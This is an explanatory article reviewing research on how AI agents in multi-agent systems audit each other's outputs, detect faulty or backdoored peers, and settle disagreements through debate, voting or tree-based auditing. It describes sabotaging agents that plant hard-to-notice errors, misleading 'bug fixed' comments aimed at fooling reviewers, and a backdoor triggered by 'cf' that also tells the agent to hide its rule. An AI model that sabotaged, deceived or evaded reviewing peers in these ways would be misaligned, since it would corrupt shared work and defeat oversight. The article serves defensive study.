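# How AI agents audit one another's outputs and filter biased information

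## What does it mean for one agent to audit another?

An AI agent is a large language model that pursues a task, usually with a role ("researcher", "tester"), tools such as web search or a code interpreter, and a way to send messages to other agents. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task by exchanging outputs. Developers build these systems because large jobs can be split into parts. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares six of them. One, MetaGPT, uses five agents to imitate a software company. Another, Camel, has only two agents, a "user" that keeps asking for improvements and an "assistant" that makes them.

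Each agent works from what the others send, so one agent can build on another's mistake. An auditor is anything that checks an output before other agents rely on it. It may be a peer, an agent that only audits, or an ordinary program.

### Messages as a graph

Researchers usually draw a multi-agent system as a graph, with a dot for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's output depends on another's. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw an arrow from agent A to agent B if A's output goes into B's context, the text that B's model reads before it writes. The arrow means only that A could influence B, since B may ignore what it reads.

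Agents often reply to each other, which creates loops in the graph. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes the loops by giving every call to a model its own dot. Two agents that send each other three messages apiece become six dots in time order, with every arrow pointing forward. This version suits auditing better because an auditor acts on one message at a time, and the same agent can be right in its first message and wrong in its third.

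Three shapes come up again and again. In a chain, A → B → C, each agent reads only its predecessor. In a fully connected group, every agent reads every other. In a hierarchy, a higher-level agent directs or collects the work of several others. (Huang and colleagues are not quite consistent about hierarchies. In prose they allow a mixture of one-way and mutual links, but their formal definition is a tree, in which no two agents can have a mutual link. The prose fits their own examples better, such as a debate system in which two debaters argue before a judge.)

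In an invented example, a council pays £12 million a year towards a bus service and will keep it if the subsidy comes to less than £4 a journey. Three agents work in a chain. The researcher copies the number of journeys from the operator's annual report but writes 4.2 million instead of 2.4 million. The analyst divides £12 million by 4.2 million and gets £2.86 a journey, when the true figure is £5. The writer then recommends that the council keep the service, "at under £3 a journey".

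A search of the final text for the number 4.2 million would find nothing. But under Xie and colleagues' definition, an agent has adopted a false claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold once the claim was removed from its context. The writer clearly meets the second condition. Xie and colleagues also distinguish factuality errors, which contradict the truth as the task defines it, from faithfulness errors, which contradict or lack support in the evidence the agent had. The researcher made both. The analyst's £2.86 is false but faithful to what the analyst received, so an auditor who compares the analyst's note with the researcher's message will find nothing wrong.

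If the council's limit had been £6, the recommendation would have been the same with the right figure or the wrong one, and anyone who scored only the final answer would have marked the whole run correct. Yu and colleagues note more generally that an agent may reject, revise or adopt a wrong input, and that quite different mixtures of the three can produce the same score. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) therefore tracks an error score along the chain and summarises the net effect as a single number, which is below one if the agents reduced the error, near one if they preserved it, and above one if they amplified it.

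In a fully connected group the bad figure reaches everybody at once, and then it can come back from several directions. Xie and colleagues model this by giving each agent that already holds the false claim one chance per round, with probability β, of passing it to each reader. A reader with *k* such neighbours adopts the claim with probability $1-(1-\beta)^k$. They fitted β at 0.37 for a decentralised mesh of agents, which means a 37% chance with one neighbour and 75% with three. (The formula treats the attempts as independent, which is a convenience. Three agents who repeat one mistaken source are not three sources.)

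A hierarchy makes an error easier to catch, at least if the coordinator sends two researchers to the same annual report. If one reports 4.2 million and the other 2.4 million, the coordinator has reason to suspect a mistake. Huang and colleagues think this is why hierarchies lost the least performance when they planted a faulty agent, though their evidence supports the ranking of the structures more than this explanation for it.

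### Error, compromise and bias

A faulty agent is one that produces wrong output, whether by mistake or by design. The researcher in the bus example made an honest error. It had the right document but misread it. Honest errors tend to leave traces because nobody has tried to hide them.

A compromised agent is different because somebody has interfered with it, possibly to get past a check. Huang and colleagues simulated this in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but introduces errors that other agents will find hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its outgoing messages. By default, it corrupts every message, putting errors in a fifth of the lines or sentences. This complicates any scheme that keeps a reputation score for each agent, because the errors are added to the messages of an agent that is working properly,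 and a check of its instructions would find nothing wrong.

Biased information errs systematically in one direction, and it can arise without a blunder or an attacker. There are several kinds of bias, and an auditor that handles one well can be useless against another.

The statistical sense of bias is the clearest. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) contrast bias with random error in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST. Random error may distort any one result but balances out on average. If ten agents estimate the number of bus journeys and their errors are random, their average will be close to the true number. If all ten rely on a passenger counter that reads 10% high, their average will also be 10% high, and using a hundred agents would not correct it.

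In everyday use, "bias" more often means a social stereotype. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) uses this sense in studying how stereotypes emerge and spread as agents talk. Schwartz and colleagues also cover US discrimination law, which distinguishes treating a person worse because of a trait such as race or sex (disparate treatment) from applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group more than others (disparate impact). Either kind of discrimination can be invisible in a single message. An agent that screens job applications can give a plausible reason for every rejection, and a discriminatory pattern appears only when somebody submits the same application under different names or counts the outcomes by group.

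Bias can also mean a one-sided opinion. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) put agents on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and had them discuss topics such as vaccine mandates and immigration. The "biased" agents stay at +2 whatever they hear, though they write a new justification every round. The neutral agents start between −1 and +1 and may move one step at a time. An auditor that looks for false statements may find nothing to reject, since a person can strongly agree with an immigration policy without getting a fact wrong. The auditor may also miss one-sided evidence, because an agent that reports only the bus routes that lost passengers can mislead the council without saying anything false.

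Bias amplification occurs when a system's output is more biased than its agents are on their own. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes disparities in a system beyond those of its individual agents. If that happens, an auditor could test every agent separately, clear them all, and miss the problem.

### Who checks, what they see, when, and what follows

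*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" only for reconstructing what a system did from trustworthy records. Work on agents that check each other needs a broader definition that includes stopping a message in transit. Under that definition, an audit is a set of four choices.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes several ways to check an agent's output. The agent can re-examine its own answer, or a peer or dedicated validator can review it. A program can run the agent's code or check whether a file it claims to have deleted is gone. Where no such test exists, operators can watch aggregate statistics for drift. A language model that scores outputs or chooses among them is called an LLM-as-judge. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that weak verifiers let wrong answers through, and the group may then build a consensus on them.

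An audit depends as much on what the auditor can see as on who the auditor is. An auditor who sees only the final bus recommendation will find nothing to object to. One who also sees the analyst's reasoning can check the division, which is correct. To find the swapped digits, the auditor needs the record of the researcher's tool call, which includes the text of the annual report. Even a recorded action may be impossible to reconstruct. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database query but leaves out its arguments and the data that came back. They therefore give a rule check three possible results, "comply", "violate" and "undecidable from the record". One missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log contains.

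Before a run, an auditor can inspect code and instructions but has no behaviour to examine. During a run, it can hold a message until it has checked it. After a run, it can trace what went wrong if the records survive, but it cannot undo actions such as sending an email. The audit point is the place in the flow of messages where an auditor steps in. In the bus chain, an audit point between the researcher and the analyst is more useful than one after the writer, because the source document is still readily available and no other agent has used the figure yet.

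Finally, the auditor must decide what to do with the output. It can pass, rewrite, or block it, roll the system back to an earlier state, or lower the weight that the group gives to the agent that wrote it. Rolling back requires the graph, because every output downstream of the bad message is suspect and the arrows show which outputs those are. Some systems add an outcome for doubtful cases. Aegis, a tool-call firewall that Nian and colleagues use as evidence, can allow a call, block it, or hold it until a human decides.

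### False accepts and false rejects

Any auditor that passes or rejects messages is a classifier. It can err by passing a wrong output, called a false accept, or by blocking a correct one, called a false reject.

Suppose 100 messages go through an audit point and 20 of them are wrong. The auditor catches 70% of the wrong messages and rejects 10% of the correct ones, so it stops 14 wrong messages and 8 correct ones. Of the 78 messages that pass, 6 are wrong, which lowers the error rate from 20% to 7.7%. But 8 of the 22 rejections (36%) are mistaken. This figure is higher than the auditor's 10% false reject rate because that rate is a share of the 80 correct messages, not of the 22 rejections.

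Now keep the same auditor and let only 2 messages in 100 be wrong. It is easier to count in thousands. Of 1,000 messages 20 are wrong, and the auditor stops 14 of them. It also stops 98 of the 980 correct ones. The 888 messages that pass contain 6 errors, under 0.7%, which looks excellent. Of the 112 rejections, 98 are mistaken: seven out of eight. In general, if a share $w$ of messages is wrong, and the auditor catches a share $c$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $r$ of the correct ones, the mistaken share of its rejections is

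$$\frac{(1-w)\,r}{(1-w)\,r + w\,c}$$

and this climbs towards one as $w$ falls, however good the auditor is, unless $r$ is exactly zero.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. Having a human review each one takes up that person's time, and letting the auditor rewrite what it rejects can introduce new errors. Suppose the auditor repairs half of the wrong messages it catches and spoils a quarter of the correct ones it stops by mistake. If 20 of 100 messages were wrong, the system ends up with 15 wrong: 6 the auditor missed, 7 it failed to repair and 2 it spoiled. If 20 of 1,000 were wrong, it spoils about 25 and the total rises to about 38, nearly double the original number. These repair rates are made up, but with other rates too, an auditor can reduce errors for a team that makes many and add them for a team that makes few.

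By the figures Nian and colleagues report, Aegis is a much more accurate classifier, though it has the narrower job of screening tool calls. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Even at that rate, if one call in 1,000 were an attack, about 12 of every 13 alarms would be false. The sample of attacks is also small, so a firewall that missed 6% of such attacks would still have about a one in 20 chance of blocking all 48.

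An obvious remedy for a mediocre auditor is to ask several auditors and take a majority vote. The classic argument for this is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version, in which a group votes between two alternatives, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, greater than one half, and whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether any other is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty. With $p = 0.7$, three voters are right 78% of the time, five 84% and eleven 92%. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. Even voters who never talk to each other will tend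 to be wrong together if they have seen the same misleading evidence, so auditors that run on the same model and read the same upstream message may make the same mistakes.

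## Can agents catch a faulty peer by reading its messages?

Agents often catch a faulty peer when the fault shows in its messages, but do much worse when the messages look sound. Researchers test this by planting a fault in a working team, so they know which agent is faulty, and measuring how much of the lost performance an auditor recovers.

### What one bad agent does to a team

Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform to rewrite agents' instructions and AutoInject to corrupt their messages in six systems: two chains, two fully connected groups and two hierarchies. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are old models now. The tasks were 164 short Python problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 Chinese sentences to translate into English, and 80 judgements of which of two chatbots answered better. Two of the six systems can only write code, so they did only the Python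 problems. Each main run had one faulty agent, and the other agents received no warning.

On a scale of 0 to 100, average scores fell by 23.7 points for the chains, 10.5 for the fully connected groups and 5.5 for the hierarchies. These are differences between scores, although Huang and colleagues print them as percentages. All three structures started near 61, so the chains lost about 39% of their starting score and the hierarchies about 9%.

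Structure may not fully explain why the debate system held up better than the chains. In both chains, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. In the debate system it was one of two debaters, so the judge still had a sound version to choose. A chain with a second coder might have held up better. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran each system with its original prompts, so the systems differed in wording as well as structure.

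With one faulty member, a GPT-4o team did worse than a single GPT-4o agent. Averaged over the tasks, the single agent scored 60.5 and a healthy team 65.8, while a team with a faulty member scored 57.2 under AutoInject and 50.3 under AutoTransform. Code scores fell the most, by an average of 22.6 points over both models, compared with 4.7 for translation.

The healthy agents noticed some errors, mainly the crude ones. AutoInject can plant syntax errors, such as a missing colon, or semantic errors, which leave code that runs but gives the wrong result. In Self-collaboration, a chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester, syntax errors barely lowered the score (76.2 to 75.6), because the system runs the code. Semantic errors lowered it to 40.9. The debate system's score rose with syntax errors, from 62.2 to 67.1. A Camel conversation suggests how this can happen. One agent spotted the planted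 error and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older mistake that neither agent had mentioned.

An agent can miss an error it would otherwise catch if the message says the work is correct. In an example from Huang and colleagues, agents find a bug in some code but miss the same bug when a comment says it has been corrected. This trick could mislead all six systems. An auditor that only reads is always vulnerable to it, because the message contains both the work and the author's description of it.

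Using stronger models doesn't fix the problem, because the saboteur gets stronger too. AutoTransform lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 teams by 11.4 points and those of GPT-4o teams by 18.2. GPT-3.5 was a poor saboteur because, as its teammates kept asking for corrections, it lost track of its instructions to do damage and started fixing things. With Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rewritten instructions lowered the hierarchies' scores by 9 points and the chains' scores by 62.

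### Telling the agents to be suspicious

Huang and colleagues then tried two auditors. The Challenger is a paragraph added to every agent's instructions that tells it to judge each incoming message "safe" or "unsafe" before doing its own job. The agents usually run on the same model, so a tester can probably find faults in a coder's work, but it may not do so unless its role allows it. The Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts every message, reads it alongside the chat history, and rewrites it if it finds deliberate errors.

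They tested both on the Python problems, with GPT-3.5 agents, in the two weaker structures of the three. The last column below shows the share of lost points that the two auditors recovered together.

| System and fault | No auditor | Challenger | Inspector | Both | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, no fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 | – |
| Self-collaboration, AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 96% |
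| Self-collaboration, AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 93% |
| Camel, no fault | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | – |
| Camel, AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 | 55% |
| Camel, AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 | 59% |

The paper's headline figure, a recovery of "up to 96.4%", comes from the best of the four faulty cases. In Camel, the two auditors recovered a little over half of the loss, leaving the system more than 13 points below its fault-free score. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues claim only that the defences "can recover partial performance", which describes the Camel results much better. One plausible reason Camel recovered less is that its agents can only read each other's text, while Self-collaboration can run its code.

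The Challenger's prompt states as fact that "there is a vicious agent participating in our collaboration" and has every agent check whether the message contains deliberate errors. The Inspector's prompt is milder, stating only that there may be such agents. In a clean system the Challenger's warning is false, so one would expect it to make agents reject good work. It lowered Self-collaboration's score by 1.6 points, or two to three problems out of 164, but did not lower Camel's.

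That is somewhat reassuring, but a final score is a poor measure of false rejects. An agent can reject a correct function, get the same function back, and pass it the second time, which adds a round but leaves the score unchanged. Huang and colleagues do not count how often agents rejected correct messages, so the false reject rate is unknown.

The test also favored a suspicious auditor, because the warning was true in every faulty run and, under AutoInject, all of the bad agent's messages contained errors. In a team that rarely errs, an equally suspicious auditor would mostly question correct work. The prompt might also let honest mistakes through, because an agent that takes it literally will flag only deliberate errors.

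### A later test of the same pair

In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) tested the Challenger and Inspector together on a newer model, gpt-4.1-mini, and much harder tasks. The agents had to build desktop and web applications, answer questions that require tools such as a web browser (the GAIA benchmark), and answer graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

The competing design was their own, MA-Mesh, which puts a small supervising program called a proxy beside each agent and routes all messages through the proxies. Before the run, a language model decides which peers each proxy should review and by what criteria, from the point of view of the proxy's own agent. If a message fails the review, the proxy sends its objections to the agent that wrote it, and that agent tries again. If the agent keeps failing or does not answer in time, a separate agent creates a replacement with revised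 instructions.

Lee and colleagues shut agents down at random and scrambled prompts and outputs by shuffling the words, deleting 60% of them or replacing 60% with random characters. MA-Mesh's task completion rate was 32.5 percentage points higher than the pair's, averaged over the benchmarks and faults. Much of this gap is unsurprising, because an Inspector has nothing to read when an agent has shut down, and the pair cannot replace an agent.

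Scrambled outputs are a fairer test, since the Inspector's job is to correct bad messages. The pair identified most of the affected agents but failed to recover from their bad messages. On web development, it identified 75% of the affected agents, the same as MA-Mesh, but completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 54% for MA-Mesh and 45% for the pair without faults. On GAIA, it identified 99% of the affected agents, more than MA-Mesh did, but solved 18% of the tasks, compared with 29% for MA-Mesh and 30% for the pair without faults.

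Lee and colleagues think this is because the pair flags too much. A scrambled message often keeps part of its meaning, and MA-Mesh lets such messages through, while the pair treats them as failures. This may be right, but they measure detection by recall, the share of affected agents that the auditor identifies, so an auditor that flagged every message would score 100%. Their main results don't include a false reject rate, which would show over-flagging directly. A simpler possible explanation is that the Inspector rewrites damaged messages itself and has to guess when most of the words are missing, whereas MA-Mesh asks the agent that wrote the message to write it again.

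Coherent deception was harder to spot than scrambled text. When an outside agent wrote malicious content into the outputs, MA-Mesh identified only 56% of the affected agents in desktop development and 60% in web development. It still completed 52% of the desktop tasks and 44% of the web tasks, while the pair completed about 4% of each.

Giving the auditor a better model helped a good deal. With Gemini 3 Flash in the proxies alone, the desktop score under scrambled outputs rose from 67.9 to 85.8. Giving the same model to the working agents instead raised it to only 79.1. (Under scrambled prompts it was the other way round, 69.5 against 73.6, perhaps because a capable worker can make more sense of a garbled instruction.)

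The designers of one of the two systems produced these results, partly on benchmarks they extended themselves, so an independent replication would be useful. MA-Mesh also assumes that its proxies and replacement agent never fail. Huang and colleagues' results on AgentVerse, a hierarchy in which a critic reviews a solver's work, suggest what can happen when a reviewing agent does fail. The system answered 14 of the 50 arithmetic questions correctly with no messages corrupted, 10 with the solver's messages corrupted, and 7 with the critic's corrupted as well.

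### Does the reasoning support the answer?

The auditors described so far look for errors in general. In *PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025), each agent checks only whether another agent's conclusion follows from that agent's reasoning, which it can do even when it does not know the subject.

They designed the method for backdoors. A backdoored agent behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then does what the attacker wants. In their experiments the trigger was the string "cf", and hidden instructions told the agent to answer C to any multiple-choice question that contained it. The instructions included worked examples and an order to conceal the rule. A company that sells ready-made prompts could plant a backdoor like this without changing the model. Agents that saw the trigger gave the wrong answer between 92% and 99% of the time.

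PeerGuard adds two steps to an ordinary exchange between two agents:

1. Each agent answers the question by following a template. It restates the question, considers every option in turn, draws a conclusion from those numbered steps, and only then gives its answer.
2. Each agent reads the other's response, says whether it agrees, and checks whether the steps contradict the final answer.

In one example, two agents with the backdoor were asked which force keeps the planets in orbit around the Sun. Both correctly explained that it is gravity, concluded that the best answer was A, and then wrote "Answer: C", which was electrical force. Each then caught the contradiction in the other's response. The trigger had changed the final letter but not the reasoning, so a compromised agent could still audit its peer.

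Fan and Li ran this experiment with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The ranges below cover both models and all four question sets. A true positive is a backdoored answer that the peer flags, and a false positive is a flagged answer to a question without the trigger.

| Compromised agents | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 77–97% | 0.5–8.4% |
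| One | 80–96% | 0.5–6.1% |
| Neither | does not apply | 0.5–7.0% |

Detection was best on easy school science (93–97%) and worst on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions (77–85%). That makes sense if the method depends on the reasoning clearly reaching the right answer, since a muddled argument is harder to contradict. When Fan and Li replaced the template with only an instruction to think step by step, detection fell to between 39% and 77%.

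A false positive rate of a few per cent is low, but triggers should be rare. If the rate were 3% and one question in 100 contained a trigger, about three out of four alarms would be false.

The larger weakness is that the consistency check tests only whether a message contradicts itself, not whether its claims are true. Suppose an agent writes that electrical attraction between the Sun and the planets holds them in orbit, that gravity is too weak at such distances, and that the answer is therefore C. Both claims about the forces are false, but the answer follows from them, so the message passes the check, as the analyst's £2.86 would in the bus example.

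A peer can still catch such an answer in the other half of the second step, where it says whether it agrees. But then it has to know some physics, or have the operator's annual report, so PeerGuard loses its special advantage. The backdoor in the experiments told agents to give false reasons if anyone asked about the rule, but its worked examples showed only a question and a letter, with no reasoning between them. An attacker could quite easily add plausible arguments for C to those examples. That would corrupt the reasoning as well, and there is little reason to expect the rates in the table to hold against such a backdoor.

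### Checking a message against old mistakes

An auditor can also look for specific errors that similar teams have made before. In *AgentDropoutV2*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give the auditor a list of these errors, arguing that a model simply asked to look for mistakes tends to endorse flawed reasoning.

The researchers build the list of errors in advance. They run a multi-agent system on training questions and keep the runs that end in a wrong answer. A stronger model (GPT-5.4) then reads each failed run together with the correct answer and describes what individual agents did wrong. Each entry in the list has a name, a definition of the error, and a description of when it tends to occur. Another model discards duplicate entries.

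During a real run, an auditor called the rectifier intercepts each agent's output before the other agents can read it. A search finds the 20 stored errors whose situations best match the current one, and the rectifier narrows these down to at most five. It then checks the output for each of these errors. If the output passes at least 60% of the checks, the other agents receive it. If not, the agent gets the rectifier's reasons and tries again. The experiments limited this to three rounds. If the output still fails after that, the rectifier withholds it.

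The 60% threshold is surprisingly lenient. With five checks, an output passes even if the rectifier finds two errors in it. Wang and colleagues reasonably want to avoid discarding too much, but a single error can make an output useless. The researcher who swapped the digits in the bus figures made only one mistake, so a rectifier that caught it would still score the message at 80% and pass it on.

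Discarding outputs can leave the last agent with too little to work from, so if the number of remaining messages falls below a minimum, the system restarts with the filter off. This keeps the system from failing outright, but the user then gets an unfiltered answer in the cases where the filter discards the most messages.

The abstract reports an average gain of 6.39 percentage points on nine sets of maths problems, with agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. That gain is for the filtered team over a single agent. Adding the filter raised the team's score from 50.9 to 53.7, a gain of 2.8 points. It added 1.8 points in a second team, whose agents had a fixed order. The filter helped more on hard problems (3.6 and 2.7 points for the two teams) than on easy ones (1.9 and 0.5).

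Some of this improvement may be noise. The average gives every set of problems equal weight, and the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so the first team's 6.7-point rise on it amounts to two more correct answers. Still, both teams improved. The store also raised the score of a team running on the larger Qwen3-14B from 52.6 to 56.3, using a list that Wang and colleagues had compiled from the smaller model's failures.

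When the researchers asked agents to review and revise their own answers without a list, the fixed team stayed at 51.7 and the other team fell from 50.9 to 48.9. This supports the researchers' case for a list. But a list can only describe mistakes that somebody has already seen, so a new kind of error won't match any entry.

### Debate

In a debate, every agent audits the others, with no separate auditor. Fan and Li describe the classic version, in which two agents first answer the question independently. Each then reads the other's answer and says whether it agrees and why. The agents revise their answers in response to the criticism and comment on each other's revisions, and they keep revising and commenting until they agree. Some versions add a judge, who reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

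In Lee and colleagues' clean runs, debate scored modestly higher than a single agent. On the graduate-level science questions, a single gpt-4.1-mini agent reasoning step by step got 64.1% right, and a debate with a judge got 66.5%. On GAIA, the figures were 28.6% and 32.3%. They ran each method three times, and the results varied by one to four points between runs, so neither difference is reliable.

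When outputs were scrambled, debate's score on the science questions fell from 66.5% to 41.4%. The Challenger and Inspector started from about the same level but fell only to 51.7%, while a single agent fell further than either, to 31.0%. Talking to peers evidently gives some protection, but an agent assigned to argue about the question may not check whether a peer's message makes sense.

A debate is also worthwhile only if it works better than a simple majority vote. In a vote, the agents answer separately and never exchange messages, so there are no debate rounds to run.

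To see what a debate must do to beat a vote, suppose that three agents each choose between two answers, that each is right with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. If they all agree at the start, assume that debate changes nothing. The interesting cases are the two-to-one splits. A vote always goes with the pair. A debate does better if a lone agent with the right answer wins over the other two, which happens with some probability $u$, and worse if a lone agent with the wrong answer wins over two who were right, with probability $v$. The difference in accuracy between the debate and the vote is

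$$3p(1-p)^2\,u - 3p^2(1-p)\,v$$

and it is positive only if

$$\frac{u}{v} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For debate to beat a vote, a lone dissenter has to be more than 2.3 times as persuasive when right as when wrong if $p = 0.7$, and more than nine times if $p = 0.9$. Better agents make debate harder to justify because a lone dissenter among them is usually mistaken. If dissenters win half the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong, then at $p = 0.7$ the group does nearly four percentage points worse than if it had just voted. If agents always defer to the majority, $u$ and $v$ are both zero, and debate gives the same result as a vote but takes longer.

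It therefore matters why agents change their answers. An agent is conforming if it abandons a correct answer because its peers disagree, without a good argument from them. Language models are at some risk of this because their training rewards following instructions. Huang and colleagues found that Camel did slightly worse with a faulty User, who gives the instructions, than with a faulty Assistant, who carries them out (25.3 against 29.3 on the Python problems). They noted that the Assistant had trouble recognising harmful instructions. The GPT-3.5 saboteurs who gave up their sabotage when teammates asked for corrections were also yielding to their peers, though in that case it happened to help.

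An attacker can affect $v$ directly by arguing persuasively. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Amayuelas and colleagues put an adversary into debates on general knowledge, medicine and law and found that its persuasiveness was crucial to the attack's success. PeerGuard's consistency check would also let a fluent false argument through.

Wang and colleagues tested a majority vote on maths problems, but they added it to teams whose agents already talk to each other, so the results don't cleanly compare voting with debate. The vote stopped the run once one answer led the next by more than two votes. One team's score rose by half a point and the other's fell by 0.7. The jury theorem would predict a larger gain from independent voters, but agents who have read each other's work are no longer independent.

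Who settles the disagreement also seems to matter. Huang and colleagues compared two groups of four GPT-3.5 agents on the 50 arithmetic questions. When all the agents exchanged answers with one another, the group got 14 right without a fault and 10 or 8 with one, depending on how the researchers introduced it. When a leader coordinated three workers, the group got 18 right without a fault and 15 or 14 with one. These differences are only a few questions, but they are consistent with the main experiment, in which the hierarchies' performance fell the least.

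## How can an auditor choose between conflicting answers without counting votes?

When most agents give the same wrong answer, a majority vote selects it even if another agent has the right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this confabulation consensus in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. The agents reach the wrong answer by similar reasoning, so their agreement looks like confirmation. Language models are prone to this because they learn from much the same data.

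*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a lone dissenter is right. Three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, about one in four. An auditor that always picked the right side would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%, while one that always sided with the dissenter would have lowered it by 19 points.

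So the auditor has to know when to overrule the majority. Much as in debate, the more often the majority is right, the more selective the auditor must be. In the split votes He and colleagues studied, the majority was right 511 times and the dissenter 175 times. To beat a vote, an auditor therefore had to be nearly three times as likely to overrule the majority when it was wrong as when it was right.

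### Judge, solver or branch auditor

Yang and colleagues compare three alternatives to voting. One is an LLM-as-judge, which reads every agent's full answer and picks one. This takes a lot of compute when there are many agents or long answers, and the judge may miss the deciding line among pages of reasoning that all the agents accept.

The judge can also see which answer is popular. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a moderator had to choose a remedy for a fault. Software engineers had correctly traced the fault to a bug, but a larger group of non-technical analysts wanted a different remedy. The moderator could shift towards the analysts' plan even when it had strongly opposed that plan at first.

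A solver works through the problem again and gives its own answer. It can ignore the majority, but it has to get every step right, and it may make the mistake that the agents made. (Yang and colleagues' solver takes in nearly as much text as their judge, so it evidently reads the agents' work too and is not a fully independent attempt.)

AgentAuditor examines only the points where the agents' reasoning diverges. It relies on the idea that a model can often tell which of two next steps is sound even if it couldn't solve the whole problem. AgentAuditor replaces only the final vote, so developers can add it to an existing team of agents.

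### How AgentAuditor works

Suppose a bus fare of £2.50 rises by 20% in January and falls by 20% in July, and four agents are asked what it is in August. A, B and C say £2.50, and D says £2.40, which is right.

AgentAuditor first splits each answer into short steps, each making one claim or doing one operation. It then builds a tree by adding the answers one at a time. For each step, a model produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning, and the program compares it with the steps that already follow the current point in the tree. If the closest one is similar enough, the new step joins it, and the stored embedding shifts slightly towards the newcomer. If none is, the step starts a new branch. Each point in the tree also records which agents passed through it. For the bus fare, the tree might look like this:

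```
Fare starts at £2.50
└─ A 20% rise is 50p, so January's fare is £3.00
   ├─ The July cut reverses the 50p rise → £2.50    (A, B, C)
   └─ The July cut is 20% of £3.00, or 60p → £2.40  (D)
```

A, B and C have become a single branch. Their argument appears once however many agents repeat it.

The program moves down from the top until it reaches a point with two or more branches, which Yang and colleagues call a critical divergence point. There it assembles a packet for the auditor with the steps the agents share, the next few steps of each branch, and a list of the agents behind each branch. It also labels the split as early or late. Early splits usually mean the agents chose different methods, while late ones tend to come from a mistake within a shared method.

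The auditor checks whether each branch's facts and arithmetic are correct, whether each step follows from the ones before, and whether the branch meets the conditions in the question. It returns a choice, a confidence score and a reason. Here it should choose D's branch, because the July cut applies to a fare of £3.00.

If the confidence score is high enough, the program drops the other branches and moves on to the next split. Otherwise, it keeps several branches, and the auditor compares the complete answers that remain at the end. This prevents one bad early decision from discarding the right answer. Accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues removed this safeguard.

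In one example from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, six friends each ate six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. One agent added the two kinds of slice together, although a cheese pizza had 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza had eight. Another counted seven people instead of six. AgentAuditor rejected both answers at the step where each went wrong and kept the third answer, which was correct.

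Merging similar steps could hide a disagreement from the auditor. "The July cut is 50p" and "the July cut is 60p" differ by one digit, and their embeddings could be close enough for the program to treat them as the same step. Yang and colleagues found that better embeddings helped only slightly, which suggests this was not a large problem on their questions.

### Training against deference

The packet includes the number of agents that support each branch, so the auditor can still side with the majority. Yang and colleagues try to train the auditor not to do this. They collect past runs in which the majority was wrong and at least one agent was right, build the tree for each run, and find the first point where the right and wrong paths split.

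Each of these points gives a preference pair. The pair has one input, which is the packet including the misleading headcount, and two possible outputs: a verdict for the minority's correct branch and a verdict for the majority's wrong branch. For each verdict, take the probability that the model in training gives it and divide by the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. Call this ratio $R_w$ for the correct verdict and $R_l$ for the wrong one. The training minimises the average of

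$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{R_l}{R_w}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the correct verdict becomes more likely relative to the wrong one than it was in the original model. Before training, both ratios are one and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the correct verdict 2.5 times as likely and the wrong one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.18 with $\beta = 1$.

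This formula, direct preference optimisation, is standard, but the choice of cases is new. In an ordinary collection of disputes, the majority is usually right, so a model can do well by learning to agree with it.

Training only on cases where the majority is wrong creates the opposite risk. Because the more popular branch is the wrong choice in every training pair, the auditor could learn to pick whichever branch has fewer supporters, which would be disastrous in normal use. Its results on questions the majority gets right are therefore as important as its success in correcting the majority's errors.

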